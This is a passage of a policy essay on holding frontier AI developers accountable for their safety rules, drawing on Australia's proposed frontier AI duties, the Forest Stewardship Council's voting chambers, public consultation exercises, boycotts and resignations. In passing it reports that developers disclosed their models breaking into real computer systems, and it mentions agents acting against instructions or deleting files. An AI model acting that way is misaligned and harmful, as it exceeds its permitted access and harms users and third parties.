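Australia is a rich democracy with its own cyber security agencies, and people elsewhere often have less protection. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) divides the problem into four gaps. A company may have no legal presence in the country where it does harm. The same system may face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another. Some governments have fewer resources than the companies they bargain with. And nobody collects evidence of the harm in one place, so it may never reach anyone with the power to act on it. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer detection systems that were trained on data from high-income countries and misdiagnose patients in poorer ones.

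These are short opinion pieces, and neither includes a count of the people who lack a remedy. Oweke's example also concerns the accuracy of a medical product, which is fairly different from a frontier developer's safety rules. Still, the jurisdictional gap follows almost directly from how these companies operate, because a developer can serve or affect people in many countries where no regulator can question it.

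In Australia, the government did, to a fair extent, speak for its citizens. Albanese took the matter up with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a parliamentary committee questioned the company, and within five months of the breach the government had announced new legislation. Elected governments also have a better claim to this role than companies do. Erman and Furendal point out that nobody has authorised technology companies to decide on other people's behalf. The British committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept.

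But a government can't object to something it doesn't know about, and Australia's did not know for most of that summer. A government is also an imperfect proxy for its public. Australian government staff took nine days to pass OpenAI's email up to the Prime Minister's office, according to messages the minister released after a senator asked for them. Many people also live under governments that have no leverage over an American company or do not answer to their own citizens.

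The third premise is therefore strongest for people in weak or undemocratic states. In a country with a capable regulator, it holds mainly for what the company can keep secret.

### A modest standard for legitimacy

If the argument succeeds, it shows that private rule-makers owe more than they now give, but not how much more. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane offer a useful measure in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They wanted a test that bodies such as the World Trade Organization could realistically pass, and they thought global democracy was out of reach for now. They also thought the consent of states was not enough, because many states do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice but to agree.

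Buchanan and Keohane's standard for legitimacy begins with the continuing consent of democratic governments. The institution must also meet three conditions. It must not persist in serious injustice, and at a minimum must respect basic human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not get from a feasible alternative. Its conduct must also broadly match its stated goals and procedures. Because outsiders often can't tell whether an institution meets these conditions, it must supply reliable information and let outside groups challenge its goals and the terms of its accountability. The three conditions count cumulatively, so an institution can be weak on one and still have some claim to legitimacy.

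Applying this standard to a company stretches it, since states did not create OpenAI, but it still helps assess OpenAI's freedom to decide when to report a breach. The first condition poses little difficulty, because the Australian episode does not show persistent abuse of human rights. The second is harder to meet, because a mandatory reporting rule is a feasible alternative and OpenAI itself supports one. Kwon's apology suggests that the company fell short of what it considered proper conduct, which bears on the third. Australia's government also could not consent to the arrangement or contest it while it did not know about the breach. OpenAI's discretion over disclosure therefore does poorly by this standard. A published safety framework would do better, at least on information, and the standard would not require its author to hold a global vote before adopting it.

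Abiri sets a more demanding standard, public authorship, which means that people should be able to recognise a rule as the work of a political community with the authority to make it. Private AI rulebooks have no such author. A company can publish reasons and set up a court-like appeals board, as Meta did for its social media platforms, but Abiri writes that "procedural polish cannot substitute for public authorship". Abiri's remedy is to move important rule-setting into institutions that the public already treats as authoritative, explain the rules in terms that local people understand, and guarantee impartial review that can change both a decision and the rule behind it.

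Abiri uses legitimacy in a sociological sense, to mean that the governed believe power is rightful. Public authorship is therefore a good predictor of resentment but a less certain guide to what people are owed. A company could win the public's trust while imposing reckless risks, and a careful public regulator could lose it. Buchanan and Keohane's conditions are more useful for deciding what a company owes, since they do not depend on whether the public is satisfied.

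Authorship raises the boundary problem again. If Australia's parliament writes the rules, only Australians are their authors, even though the same developer's agents can also reach Indonesians.

### Australia's proposed rules

On 24 September the government published the terms for a rapid review of the breach. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference* covered whether Australia's reporting requirements, offences and penalties were adequate. The department led the review with other public bodies, including Services Australia, whose own handling of the email was part of what happened. In separate advice sent on 12 October, the parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

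The review made 18 recommendations, and on 10 November the government said it accepted them all. One is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to consider reforming the criminal law. One option is an offence of failing to prevent harm, which a company would commit if a model it developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The government has kept the full review secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

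On the same day ministers announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six proposed duties:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of models
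- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". That would give Australians all three parts of accountability, with the regulator acting for them.

So far this is only a plan. The government has not said which companies count as frontier developers, what counts as an incident, how soon "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties will be. In September a minister hoped to introduce bills by the end of the year, but the government now plans to introduce them in 2027.

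Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises the committee's final report, which adds detail in 46 non-binding recommendations. One would stop regulators from penalising a company on the basis of its mandatory disclosures about possible unauthorised activity, although they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found. Companies would have less reason to hide a breach, but victims might reasonably worry that prompt disclosure would also make a penalty less likely.

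The plan would do much less for people outside Australia. They could read the published frameworks, but the incident reports would go to the Australian government, and people elsewhere would have to rely on it to pass on warnings. Tying the rules to companies that wish to operate in Australia may also leave a gap in protection for Australians, because an AI agent can access an Australian website from anywhere, even if its developer has never sought customers in Australia.

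## Voice in making and contesting the rules

Voice means trying to change a body's conduct by taking part, objecting or complaining. For example, someone in Jakarta who thinks an American developer's safety framework sets too lax a threshold for help with pathogens can write to the company and say so. The value of voice depends mainly on what the company has to do in response. The table ranks forms of voice by the duty they place on the rule-maker, from lightest to heaviest.

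| Grade | What the rule-maker must do | What the person in Jakarta can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Receive the objection | Somebody at the company will read her letter |
| Reasoned reply | Answer the objection in public and give reasons | She will learn why the threshold stayed where it was, and can attack the reasons |
| Shared vote | Count her vote, or her representative's, in the decision | The threshold will change if enough other voters agree with her |
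| Veto | Drop a proposed rule if she or her group refuses it | No new threshold can take effect without her group's consent |

Only duties count here. A chief executive who chooses to read letters from the public does not give the writers a right to an answer, and the next chief executive may ignore the letters.

A heavier duty isn't always better for the public. A veto over new rules protects existing ones, so if the current threshold is lax, it mostly helps people who want the threshold to stay lax.

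### The problem of disregard

Stewart (2014), in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance*, explains why outsiders need a voice. Global regulators tend to focus on powerful states and well-organised businesses and to neglect people who are poor, scattered or badly organised, a problem Stewart calls disregard. Disregard can be procedural, as when a body never finds out how its decision will affect a group, refuses to hear from the group, or leaves the group's concerns out of its stated reasons. It can also be substantive, meaning that a decision harms people unjustifiably because nobody gave their interests enough weight. One of his examples is the cholera that United Nations peacekeepers brought to Haiti through poor sanitation. About 8,000 people died, and the UN refused to compensate the victims.

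A specialised body can disregard outsiders' interests without malice, because it concentrates on its mission and on the members who fund it. At the global level, there is usually no legislature or court above it to make it consider other interests.

Stewart, too, holds that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle someone to regard. He thinks the claim is strongest when a decision seriously harms a distinct group. Whether a purely private body owes such regard depends on how much power it has, how badly its decisions can hurt people, and whether a public authority can correct it.

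Stewart is pessimistic about giving neglected people a vote, for three reasons. Members rarely want to share power. Voters with other priorities can slow a specialised body down or pull it away from its task. And somebody, quite possibly the body itself, has to decide who speaks for people who have no organisation. This last problem is particularly bad for AI safety. Almost everybody might catch an engineered disease, and they can't all meet and choose a delegate as the villagers whom a dam would displace can.

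Stewart therefore puts more hope in three procedures: openness, a chance to comment on proposals, and a duty to give reasons. Each makes the others more useful. Suppose a developer had to publish a draft threshold along with the evidence for it. Biologists and health ministries could then send in objections, and the developer would have to answer the main ones when it published the final version. It could still ignore the best objection, but readers would see that it had, and they could compare its answers with the evidence and with the reasons it gave the year before.

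None of this amounts to accountability on Stewart's definition, because people who can only comment cannot impose a sanction. People with a vote don't hold the rule-maker to account either, because they help make the rule. A rule-maker's reasons have much more force when a tribunal can review them. The Court of Arbitration for Sport once set aside a boxer's exclusion from the Olympics because the boxing federation had not justified departing from its earlier rules.

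Comment procedures also have a poor record of attracting the people they are supposed to help. The Basel Committee, through which central banks and supervisors set standards for banks, publishes its drafts and invites comments from anyone. Large banks sent most of the comments, and non-governmental organisations took no substantial part, even though consumers had an enormous collective stake in the outcome. Stewart still thinks weak groups do better with such procedures than without them, because the alternative is informal dealing among insiders. That seems plausible, although he bases it on general experience with public interest law, not on a comparison of outcomes.

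### The Forest Stewardship Council's three chambers

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), a private body that certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, has gone further than most by giving its members a vote. Its highest authority is a General Assembly of its members, who may be organisations or individuals but not government agencies.

Each FSC member belongs to an economic, social or environmental chamber. Each chamber has a third of the votes, split equally between a North and a South sub-chamber, for members from richer and poorer countries respectively. Within a sub-chamber, organisations together hold 90 per cent of the vote and individuals 10 per cent. The organisations in the Southern social sub-chamber, for example, hold 15 per cent of all the votes, and the individuals in it about 1.7 per cent, however many of them there are.

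A motion has to clear three hurdles under the rules that FSC (2025) set for its assembly in Panama City. Members with more than half of the voting power in every chamber must take part. A simple majority in every chamber must support the motion, leaving out abstentions. And two-thirds of the votes across the whole assembly must be in favour. Some invented results show how the last two hurdles work together:

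| Economic chamber in favour | Social chamber in favour | Environmental chamber in favour | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 100% | 100% | 83% | Fails, for want of an economic majority |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails, for want of two-thirds overall |
| 51% | 75% | 75% | 67% | Passes |

Each chamber therefore has a veto, and the South has a weaker one. If every member votes, and the whole South opposes a motion that the whole North supports, each chamber splits evenly and the motion fails. But the rules do not require a separate Southern majority, so a motion that is popular in the North can pass if enough Southern members support it. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* calls the result of a successful vote consensus, meaning the absence of sustained opposition, not unanimity.

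Neither the board nor the staff can modify a motion once it has passed. The board must carry it out within a reasonable time, report on progress, and tell the members if the motion turns out to be unworkable. A developer that invites public comment on its safety framework accepts no comparable duty.

The balance between chambers does not extend to the order of debate. Before the 2025 assembly, members ranked the policy motions in a survey to decide that order, and every member's answer counted equally. A chamber with many members could therefore have more influence over the agenda than over the votes. The order matters because any motion the assembly doesn't reach lapses. Members also had to submit motions by the end of January for a meeting in late October, and could amend at most three of them during the meeting. People who live beside a certified forest but belong to no member organisation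 may observe the debate if they register and there is room, but they may not speak.

### Influence and deadlock in the chambers

The FSC's rules on North-South parity gave the two groups equal votes but not equal influence. Stewart reports Klaus Dingwerth's finding that the standards still favoured Northern interests disproportionately. Some parts of the South were well represented on paper, but their representatives could lack the money or influence to affect decisions. Dingwerth's study was published in 2008, so it is weak evidence about the present membership. The problem is not limited to forestry, though, because members who can't afford to take part in months of negotiation before a vote have less influence over what is decided.

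Vetoes can also produce long stalemates. FSC members argued for more than a decade about how far to allow logging in intact forest landscapes, which are large areas of forest without roads or settlements. In 2025 the assembly passed a motion to move from fixed thresholds towards judging conservation by its outcomes. *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, published by Utrecht University, the proposer's employer, reports that an overwhelming majority voted for it. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists it as one of 16 successful motions. A body with three vetoes can therefore still make decisions, even on its most contentious subject, but ten years is a very long time in AI. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy less than two and a half years after first publishing it.

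Critics make a different complaint, that business has captured the process. In *Key changes blocked by industry at "make or break" FSC meeting*, Earthsight, an environmental investigations group, accuses the timber industry of organising to veto the most important changes. It also attacks the 2022 assembly in Bali for reversing the FSC's position on companies that had turned natural forest into plantations. The trade news site Timberbiz treated the motion on forest conversion, one of 14 that passed, as a much-anticipated achievement.

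The accusation of a veto fits motions that failed, but not the change on conversion, which also needed majorities in the social and environmental chambers. Either many of their members thought it a reasonable bargain, or they felt they had no better option. The second is hard to rule out because timber companies can switch to rival forest labels, which gives the economic chamber some leverage beyond its third of the votes.

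### Europe's committee on AI standards

The committee drafting Europe's AI standards, CEN and CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), has no such chambers. AI systems that meet its standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act requirements they cover. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members (about 79) came from companies or consultancies and 9 per cent (about 13) from civil society.

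The count comes from a critic of the process, and numbers are only a rough guide to influence. A consultant may have no client with a stake in a particular clause, and one persistent expert can get a lot of text changed. But numbers matter more in a drafting committee than in the FSC. If companies sent twice as many people to an FSC assembly, the economic chamber would still have a third of the votes. In a drafting committee, those extra people could attend twice as many meetings and write twice as much of the draft.

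National standards bodies hold the final vote on a European standard. European consumer, trade union and environmental organisations can comment and take part in the drafting, but can't vote. The European bodies, like the FSC, define consensus as an absence of sustained opposition. The FSC tests for this by counting votes in each chamber. In a standards committee, the leadership instead judges whether the opposition is serious enough and whether it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, so a small group depends on the leadership's view of its importance.

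Taking part is also expensive. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, identify shortages of money and technical expertise as common barriers for civil society. They also find that newcomers to standards work have to learn rituals and norms that favour established players, in forums that tend to treat questions of value as technical ones. A large company can pay an engineer to follow the drafts for years and treat this as a cost of selling its products in Europe, while a small charity has to take someone off other work and has no sales to cover the expense.

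### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

AI companies have tried to bypass organised interests by asking ordinary people directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, which Cohen and Suzor mention as one of the more ambitious experiments of its kind. A "constitution" is a written list of principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. About 1,000 American adults said which principles a chatbot should follow, using Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

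Anthropic's staff then removed duplicate statements, merged similar ones and reworded them to suit the training method. The resulting public constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on a standard test.

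Anthropic kept its own constitution rather than adopting the public's, but it added a principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024. In January 2026 it published a new and much longer constitution written by its own staff. The 2023 participants had no vote on whether to keep their principles.

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank several possible answers to sensitive questions and explain their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, and looked for disagreements. People mostly agreed with the Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and left others alone. For example, it declined to let its models produce political content tailored to particular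 groups, saying this could enable political targeting on a large scale.

| | Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | OpenAI's collective alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Countries | United States only | 19 |
| Method | Proposing principles and voting on them | Ranking a model's answers |
| What changed | A research model, and later one principle for Claude 3 | Some passages of the Model Spec |
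| Did the company have to accept the result? | No | No |
| Did it have to answer? | No | No, though it explained some refusals |

OpenAI's explanation has some of the value of a reasoned reply, because readers can argue with it. But OpenAI gave it voluntarily and could drop the practice before its next revision. Both exercises therefore belong at the hearing grade.

Both companies also chose the questions. The participants discussed how a chatbot should talk to people, but had no opportunity to say how much pathogen risk a company may impose on strangers or when it should delay a release. According to interviews with AI practitioners that Cohen and Suzor cite, commercial laboratories tended to seek quick public input on narrow matters, and seldom on what problem to work on. Cohen and Suzor think a company may leave out contentious subjects unintentionally.

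Even with a good sample, polling can also miss threats that fall mainly on a minority. Cohen and Suzor point out that most people may fail to recognise such threats. For instance, a safety filter that works only in English could serve speakers of a small language badly, and a sample of 1,000 people might include none of them.

### What employees can say

Employees know what their company is doing before it publishes anything, and the company can't operate without them. The July 2026 employee letter "Pacing the Frontier" is an example of insider voice. Like any open letter, it didn't oblige management to agree or even answer, so on its own it also belongs in the hearing grade.

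A letter has more weight when its signatories are prepared to leave. In November 2023 the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign, and within days he was back and most of the board had gone. Investors were also pressing for his return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it. Cohen and Suzor add that the dismissal looked arbitrary because the board had failed to give clear and persuasive reasons for it.

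The episode also shows why employees may not reliably represent the affected public. They used their power to overrule a board whose formal duty was to the company's public mission. They may have been right to do so, but many of them also owned a stake in the company, and people who were affected only by its products could not make a comparable threat.

### The case for contestability

Cohen and Suzor argue that companies have concentrated too much on getting people to agree and too little on letting them object. They want rules to be contestable, so that outsiders can challenge a decision and the system has to respond. Reasonable people disagree about what the public interest requires, and people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models that no consultation covered. A consultation records opinion only once, while a right to object lets people come back when a rule goes wrong. The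 prospect of a challenge also gives the company a reason to be careful beforehand.

They set out three conditions for this. People need to be able to organise, because few individuals have the time or money to challenge a company alone. Power has to be divided, so that an objector who fails with one office can try another. And outsiders need information that doesn't come from the company.

Their example is robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, often unlawfully. Individual complaints helped to expose it, but so did a whistle-blower, press coverage, a class action, the Ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and finally a Royal Commission. It illustrates why several channels are better than one. However, robodebt was run by a government that parliament and the courts already oversaw, and someone who objects to a private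 safety framework has far fewer channels for challenging it.

Cohen and Suzor propose that public interest groups take part when rules are written as well as when they are enforced. Groups would qualify by meeting objective criteria, so that a company couldn't invite only groups friendly to it. Standards committees could let members publish dissenting opinions and open the post of chair to challenge. Some proposals go further, such as appeal panels with power over the company or public seats on a regulator's board.

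A right to sue would achieve less than it appears to unless the law also set limits for courts to apply. For example, even if California's SB 53 let campaign groups sue, they would be as powerless against a lax threshold as the Attorney General is.

Many activists distrust consultation because it can give a company cover. Sherry Arnstein, who studied citizen participation in American cities, warned in 1969 that powerful people could use participation to claim to have considered every side while changing nothing. Stewart reports that critics describe the advisory roles global bodies offer to campaign groups as window dressing. The worry is justified whenever the company picks the questions, interprets the answers and decides what to do with them. It is a weaker argument against a duty to reply, because a company that has to publish the strongest objections next to its replies gets much less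 cover from having consulted.

Others object that organised groups don't represent the public, and considerable evidence supports them. Stewart finds that well-funded Northern groups take part more often, and more effectively, than Southern ones. Cohen and Suzor cite a study of Decide Madrid and vTaiwan, two well-known experiments in online democracy, in which networks of well-connected citizens learned to exploit the rules. Even a guaranteed seat may go to an intermediary. Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) note in *AI Global Governance* that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, reserves a permanent board seat for civil society, but the people who receive the vaccines have no direct voice in running it.

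Cohen and Suzor reply that people will organise whether or not a procedure allows for it, and that presenting a process as open only to individuals makes organised participants harder to spot. They argue that it is better to admit groups openly and pay for poorer ones to take part. This is a fair answer where a group can only object, but it is less convincing where the group has a vote or a veto, because it could block a safeguard that the people it claims to speak for badly want.

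Some matters are also unsuitable for open comment. The detailed questions in a test of whether an AI model can help make biological weapons could be useful to an attacker. Cohen and Suzor accept that not every decision should be open to the same people or to the same degree. A developer could keep such questions confidential and still invite objections to the risk threshold, because the public can argue about how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable without knowing how to grow a pathogen.

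## Exit from a rule-maker or its standard

Exit means withdrawing custom, labour, membership or recognition from a body. When a developer ignores an objection to its safety framework, for example, some of the objectors can stop dealing with the developer. Nobody needs its permission to leave, but leaving only has an effect if the developer values what is being withdrawn.

### Hirschman's theory

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1994) reprints an extract from the 1970 book in which the economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard theory of exit. He asked how a firm or other organisation finds out that it is getting worse. Managers realise that something is wrong when customers leave and revenue falls, and they learn what is wrong from the customers who stay and complain.

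A company learns little from a cancellation alone about why the customer left. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* describes a software developer in Singapore who was already annoyed by ChatGPT's coding and rambling answers. He cancelled after learning that OpenAI's president had given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump. His cancellation would look the same in OpenAI's accounts whatever his reason, and the company could learn that the donation played a part only because he answered a survey that popped up when he cancelled.

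Easy exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts the example that prompted Hirschman's thinking, the poor performance of Nigeria's railways. Businesses shipping cargo were the customers most likely to complain, but they switched to trucks. The managers could tolerate the lost revenue because the government owned and subsidised the railways, and they no longer had to listen to their most demanding customers. An AI developer could end up in a similar position, because the few customers who read safety frameworks are the likeliest to move to a stricter rival, and those who remain may never ask about the pathogen threshold.

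Loyalty delays exit because someone attached to a company will complain for a while before leaving. This gives the managers time to respond, and they have more reason to listen if they know that person could still leave. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, objects that Hirschman treats loyalty almost entirely as something that delays exit, and that people respond to decline in more ways than his theory covers.

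Some evidence from other industries supports the link between competition and complaints. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) modelled customers as more likely to use voice in concentrated markets, and tested the model on tweets to American airlines. In *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, Beard, Macher and Mayo showed that competition could in theory either increase or reduce complaints, but their data on local telephone service largely supported Hirschman. However, unlike passengers on a late flight, a chatbot's users cannot tell when something is wrong if its developer tolerates too much pathogen risk.

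Hirschman also saw that exit achieves little when every firm has the same defect, because each firm replaces the customers it loses with its rivals' unhappy customers. This is a serious problem for AI safety because the leading developers copy each other's frameworks.

### Who can leave, and at what cost

| Who leaves | What they withdraw | Who can do it | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Payments and use | Anyone who pays for or uses the product | Little for a casual user. A business may have to retrain staff and repeat its security checks |
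| Employees | Labour and expertise | Staff who can afford to go | Salary, shares they do not yet own, and influence inside the company |
| Investors | Capital | Shareholders who can find a buyer | Future gains, and perhaps a poor price |
| Member firms | Membership, fees and compliance | Companies in a voluntary scheme | The scheme's label, and some reputation if buyers care |
| Governments | Purchases, recognition or market access | States with buying power or the means to test | Loss of the product, or the expense of testing and regulating it |

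Selling shares gives investors limited power over a company. A shareholder who sells passes the shares to somebody else, so the company loses no money straight away. It suffers only if so many sell that raising new capital becomes more expensive. Investors may also sell because they think the company spends too much on safety.

Many individual customers would lose little by leaving an AI provider. *What is Generative AI Worth?* reports an experiment that measured how much US adults would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the median was $11.40, but the mean was $124.50 because a minority would require much more. Customers should lose less by switching to another chatbot than by giving them all up.

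People also keep paying for things they no longer want. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happened at ten subscription services when a customer's payment card was replaced, which forces the customer to renew actively or drop the service. Cancellations were much higher in those months. A company therefore can't take a lack of cancellations as approval of its conduct.

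### What the company leaves out of its sum

Exit can fail even when customers notice a problem. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue omits a safeguard that would stop its AI from helping users with pathogens, and 2 per cent of its customers leave for a year in protest. If they spend as much as the average customer, the company loses $200 million. The safeguard would cost $300 million, so the company is $100 million better off without it.

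The omission creates a one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic that would do $1 trillion of harm to people who are not customers, which is an expected harm of $1 billion. Spending $300 million to prevent it would be well worth it for the world, but the company doesn't count harm to non-customers. It would make the same choice if the expected harm were $100 billion.

The safeguard pays for itself only if more than 3 per cent of customers leave, since 3 per cent of $10 billion is $300 million. But a company with fewer customers also spends less on computing, which raises the threshold. If it saves half of the lost revenue, more than 6 per cent would have to leave. Customers who stay away for two years cost the company twice as much, which lowers the threshold.

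Liability can change the result even if no more customers leave. If the company expected to pay for more than a tenth of the harm, its expected bill would exceed $100 million. That bill and the lost revenue together would make the safeguard worth buying.

### Customers who switched in 2026

Paying customers of AI companies switch often. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments, which found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI kept between 20 and 45 per cent of their paying customers from one year to the next. PNC, a bank, found that such subscriptions last only seven months on average, although it describes them as "getting stickier", according to CBS News.

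Switching rose around major model releases, which suggests that people were mostly looking for a better product. But card records don't show motives, and the study left out free users and business accounts. It has not been peer reviewed, and one of its four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, which supplied the data.

The clearest case of customers leaving over a company's rules began in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the US Department of Defense use its models without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own deal with the department. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 per cent on 28 February from the day before, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic's Claude went to the top of Apple's US app store.

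The effect on use was much smaller. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 per cent that Saturday, but Lee found a drop of only 2 per cent compared with the previous week. QuitGPT, a campaign that had started in January over OpenAI's political ties, claimed more than 2.5 million supporters by early March. KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this total included people who had only pledged to stop or shared a post, and that ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users. The boycott also cannot explain all of Claude's growth, since The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) dates the upturn in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025.

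On 2 March OpenAI announced new contract language, which it sets out in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The language bars deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI added that the department's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) connects the change to a widespread backlash, but the backlash included public criticism as well as cancellations, and OpenAI's announcement did not mention the boycott. It is therefore hard to know how much exit contributed to the change.

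The concession was also narrow. RANE's *OpenAI to amend deal with Pentagon amid backlash* (2026) notes that Sam Altman mentioned no change on autonomous weapons, and The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled explanations raised more questions about its willingness to do the government's bidding. The new surveillance clause protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", so it does nothing for foreigners, who are the likelier targets of military surveillance.

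In the same dispute, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and the department said it would label the company a supply-chain risk. A very large customer was using exit to punish a developer for keeping a restriction. Exit pushes a company towards whatever the people leaving want, which may be a weaker rule.

### Resignations

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but feared that it would as the race intensified.

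Hirschman wrote that the hippies came close to using voice by making their exit so spectacular. Coxon's resignation was similar, since his post gave his reasons at length and drew more than 125 million views. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

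On 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. The timing suggests that the resignation may have prompted these promises, but there are other possible causes. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes several weeks of growing discussion, Altman said that OpenAI had been debating the pace of development for weeks, and both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems. Any of these could have led to the promises without the resignation. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* judged it too early to know whether Coxon's resignation would change anything.

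In 2024, press reports revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI soon dropped the threat. That lowered the financial risk for employees who left and spoke out, but it didn't change the safety framework.

Resignation has the drawback that Hirschman identified in the railways. If the staff most worried about safety leave, the company loses the people who would have objected internally to its next release.

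### When the regulated leave

Companies can leave too, so exit threatens any voluntary scheme that restrains them. Environmental groups, timber businesses and others founded the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) in 1993. Within a few years, the American paper and timber industry's trade association started its own programme, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. European forest owners set up another rival in 1999, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification. This European scheme later recognised the American one, and it now covers more forest than the FSC.

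If the FSC bans logging in a type of forest where a timber company earns a lot of money, the company can move to a rival label and keep a green logo on its products, because few shoppers know the difference. The FSC then loses the company's fees and the power to inspect that forest. This gives FSC members a reason to be more lenient with the next company, even though the social and environmental chambers have as many votes as before.

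Competition between standards has some advantages. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative at first relied on companies to report on themselves and later added outside audits, which made it look more credible beside the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC). Some forest owners would never have joined the FSC, so a weaker label at least brought them under some rules. But the regulated companies choose the label, and they have an obvious interest in picking the cheapest one that buyers will accept.

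Meta raises a similar problem, although it refused to join a common effort rather than leaving one. In September 2026 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) quotes him saying that every lab has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely. According to *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026), his two main reasons were that safety would become a selling point, because users would not want agents that act against their instructions, and that companies face liability if their systems do harm. As evidence, he said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

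The market argument works best for harm to the user. If an agent deletes a customer's files, she has good reason to switch to another agent. The argument does not work for the pathogen example, where the attacker is the customer. He wants a model that follows his instructions, but the people who fall ill would have been safer with one that did not.

Liability is the better of the two arguments, because it can protect people who have no dealings with the company. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. A settlement that large would matter to any company, but it came many years after the products, and the states had the lawyers to pursue their claims. Victims of an epidemic in a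 poor country would struggle to prove which model had helped the attacker, and the damage could exceed the company's value.

Zuckerberg's critics must also answer the objection that a shared standard could limit competition. Thomas reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, urged people to be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from antitrust law while lobbying for new regulation. If the industry body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning gave all three the same lax threshold, customers who wanted a stricter one would need a developer outside it, which could in principle be Meta.

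Even so, Meta's approach is a poor way to manage catastrophic risks. An attacker needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so the public's safety depends on the most careless developer. Customers cannot make that developer careful by switching to its competitors.

### Governments that build their own tests

A government can refuse to rely on a company's or a foreign body's judgement that a model is safe. If its market is large enough, it can make access conditional on meeting its own rules, as the European Union does and Australia proposes to do. It can also build the capacity to test models itself, so that it has its own grounds for rejecting one.

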